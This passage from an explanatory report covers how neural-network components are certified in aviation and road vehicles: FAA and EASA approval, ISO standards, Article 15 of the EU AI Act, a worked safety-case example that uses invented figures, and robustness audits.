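The FAA also has doubts about the joint standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks it puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the resulting network. In meetings with industry, the FAA has described characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. One is sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input changes, which a Lipschitz constant bounds. Others are the expected error, the confidence in the output,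 and whether the data cover all valid inputs. A certificate fits this approach fairly well because it concerns the finished network rather than how it was developed, but it would provide evidence for only one or two of the characteristics.

In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to work on harmonising their approval procedures for advanced technologies (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). Bezzecchi and colleagues expect that manufacturers will have to do much of the work twice without a common process.

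### Which learned functions have approval

The clearest success, though a modest one, is a small neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend a cruising altitude. It replaces an algorithm that needed more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at level D. In an approved issue paper, Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance, but this agreement does not itself approve a product. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) quotes a Collins engineer who says that the work with the FAA took over a year and was meant to test the approval route.

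Daedalean, the company that helped EASA develop the W-shaped process, aimed for level C with PilotEye, which uses cameras to find other aircraft. AIN (2025) reported in June 2025 that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that the company expected approval by the end of that year. In October 2025 AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI technology had yet been approved for civil aviation. EASA (2026) described its AI work to other authorities in September 2026 without naming an approved product, but the paper deals with policy, so this is only weak evidence that there was none.

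Researchers have shown that the usual development process can accommodate some learned functions, such as reading runway signs, up to level C. Levels A and B have no agreed method, and EASA will not accept applications for them at first. Much of the research on certificates uses collision avoidance and automatic landing as examples, and failures in these functions can be serious enough to require level A or B.

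### Road vehicles and the ISO standards

For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in December 2024. It extends two older standards to AI components. ISO 26262 covers electronic faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera blinded by the sun. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer derives the AI components' requirements from the safety of the whole vehicle and then argues, with evidence about the data, the tests and the design, that the remaining risk is acceptable. A robustness certificate can be part of that evidence. The specification is voluntary, and following it does not replace approval by an authority.

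ISO/IEC 24029 is the standard most closely related to certificates. Its second part, published in 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove properties of neural networks, including stability (the output stays the same over a given set of inputs) and sensitivity (how much the output can change). The standard does not set a radius that a car or an aircraft has to reach, because that depends on the use, so a company can follow it and still prove a property that has no bearing on safety.

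### Article 15 of the AI Act

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be accurate, robust and secure against attack to an appropriate degree, and must stay so throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. The article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and other attacks. It does not define an appropriate level or require a proof. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider that breaks its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

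An AI system under the Act can be a single component in a larger machine, so compliance with Article 15 doesn't establish that the machine is safe. The article also doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, which have their own approval laws. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 108 creates this obligation for aviation, which is why EASA drafted NPA 2025-07.

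The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its obligations start in stages. Under the original text, Article 15 applied from 2 August 2026 to listed uses, such as safety components in road traffic management or the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products such as lifts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should therefore check the current consolidated text for the binding date.

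| Document | Evidence it asks for | About what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | tests and analysis, with proof as an option | learned component, linked to the system's safety assessment | second issue published, third proposed |
| NPA 2025-07 | evidence of AI assurance | AI-based system | proposal |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | controlled development and verification | models with their data processing | draft |
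| FAA issue papers | whatever the FAA and the applicant agree | individual product | in use |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | argument supported by tests and analysis | AI component and its effect on the vehicle | published |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | proof | neural network | published |
| AI Act, Article 15 | no particular kind | "AI system" | law, applied in stages |

### The safety case

A safety case is the document that connects evidence about components to a claim about the system. It states the claim, breaks it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each, so that an outsider can check the argument.

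In a simplified example with invented figures, the main claim is that the taxiing aircraft leaves the runway at most 10 times in a million hours in dry weather and daylight. A real safety case would also need similar claims about the angle and the on-board computer.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Permitted failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft stays on the runway if the position estimate is never wrong by more than 1 metre | closed-loop proof | 0 |
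| Without camera noise, the estimate is wrong by at most 0.6 metres | tests on labelled pictures | 5 |
| Camera noise up to size r moves the estimate by at most 0.4 metres | robustness certificate | 0 |
| Camera noise never exceeds r | measurements of the camera | 3 |
| The aircraft taxis only in dry weather and daylight | tests of a run-time monitor | 2 |

The two errors add up to the 1 metre that the closed-loop proof allows, and the permitted failures add up to 10. None of those failures are allotted to the certificate, because it holds with certainty. But without the certificate, an engineer could infer nothing about the position error from measurements of the camera noise.

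All 10 permitted failures are allotted to claims about the world, which a verifier can't prove. Supporting the second claim alone would take 600,000 hours of taxiing without a failure, so a real developer would probably add a monitor for position errors and rewrite the argument to rely on it. A larger certified radius would make the fourth claim easier to support, but not the second.

Reviewers can also challenge a specific claim in the argument. If someone finds that tyre marks from a busy summer cause errors of 0.8 metres, the second claim is false. The certificate is still correct, but the argument no longer supports the main claim.

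Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, propose a method for building such arguments and apply it to a driverless regional train. They consider it impractical to measure "robustness" in general, so they break it down into specific conditions until each requirement is clearly met or not met. The train, unlike a vehicle inside a factory, has to cope with fog and heavy rain. They warn that a fixed threshold for a component's score can create false confidence when the score's effect on the safety of the system is unclear. They want experts in safety, AI and the application to judge the evidence together and record their reasons. This makes the argument easier to examine, but its strength still depends on the experts' judgement.

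Paul and colleagues organise their argument for the runway system around three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative way to show compliance. Intent means that the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified. Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond the specification does no unacceptable harm. A robustness certificate mostly supports correctness. It can't show that the specification was right, which was the problem with the collision avoidance properties that covered only the last second before a collision.

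### What an audit should ask for

Owotogbe and colleagues' study of robustness audits gives some idea of what practitioners expect. They derived 43 audit requirements from 74 publications, selected from 2,890 records, and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% expressed agreement or strong agreement. They added a 44th requirement, on external components and suppliers, in response to the practitioners' comments.

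The researchers note that because failures can also arise between components, it is hard to tell whether tests of the model are enough and what evidence a conclusion about the system needs. This supports the view that evidence about a model cannot by itself establish the robustness of the system. But they drew this point from their review of earlier work and did not test it by comparing audits with later failures. High agreement is also unsurprising when the requirements are sensible and place no burden on the respondents. The search covered only publications that mention practitioners and an interview or survey, so it probably missed much of the technical work on verification.

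An auditor's level of access limits which certificates they can check. An auditor who can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs can't repeat a branch-and-bound proof or calculate a Lipschitz constant, because both require the weights. Randomised smoothing needs only the outputs, so the auditor could check these certificates independently if the system accepts enough noisy copies of each input. The auditor also needs the developer's records to find out whether the product uses the certified network and whether anyone has retrained it since certification.
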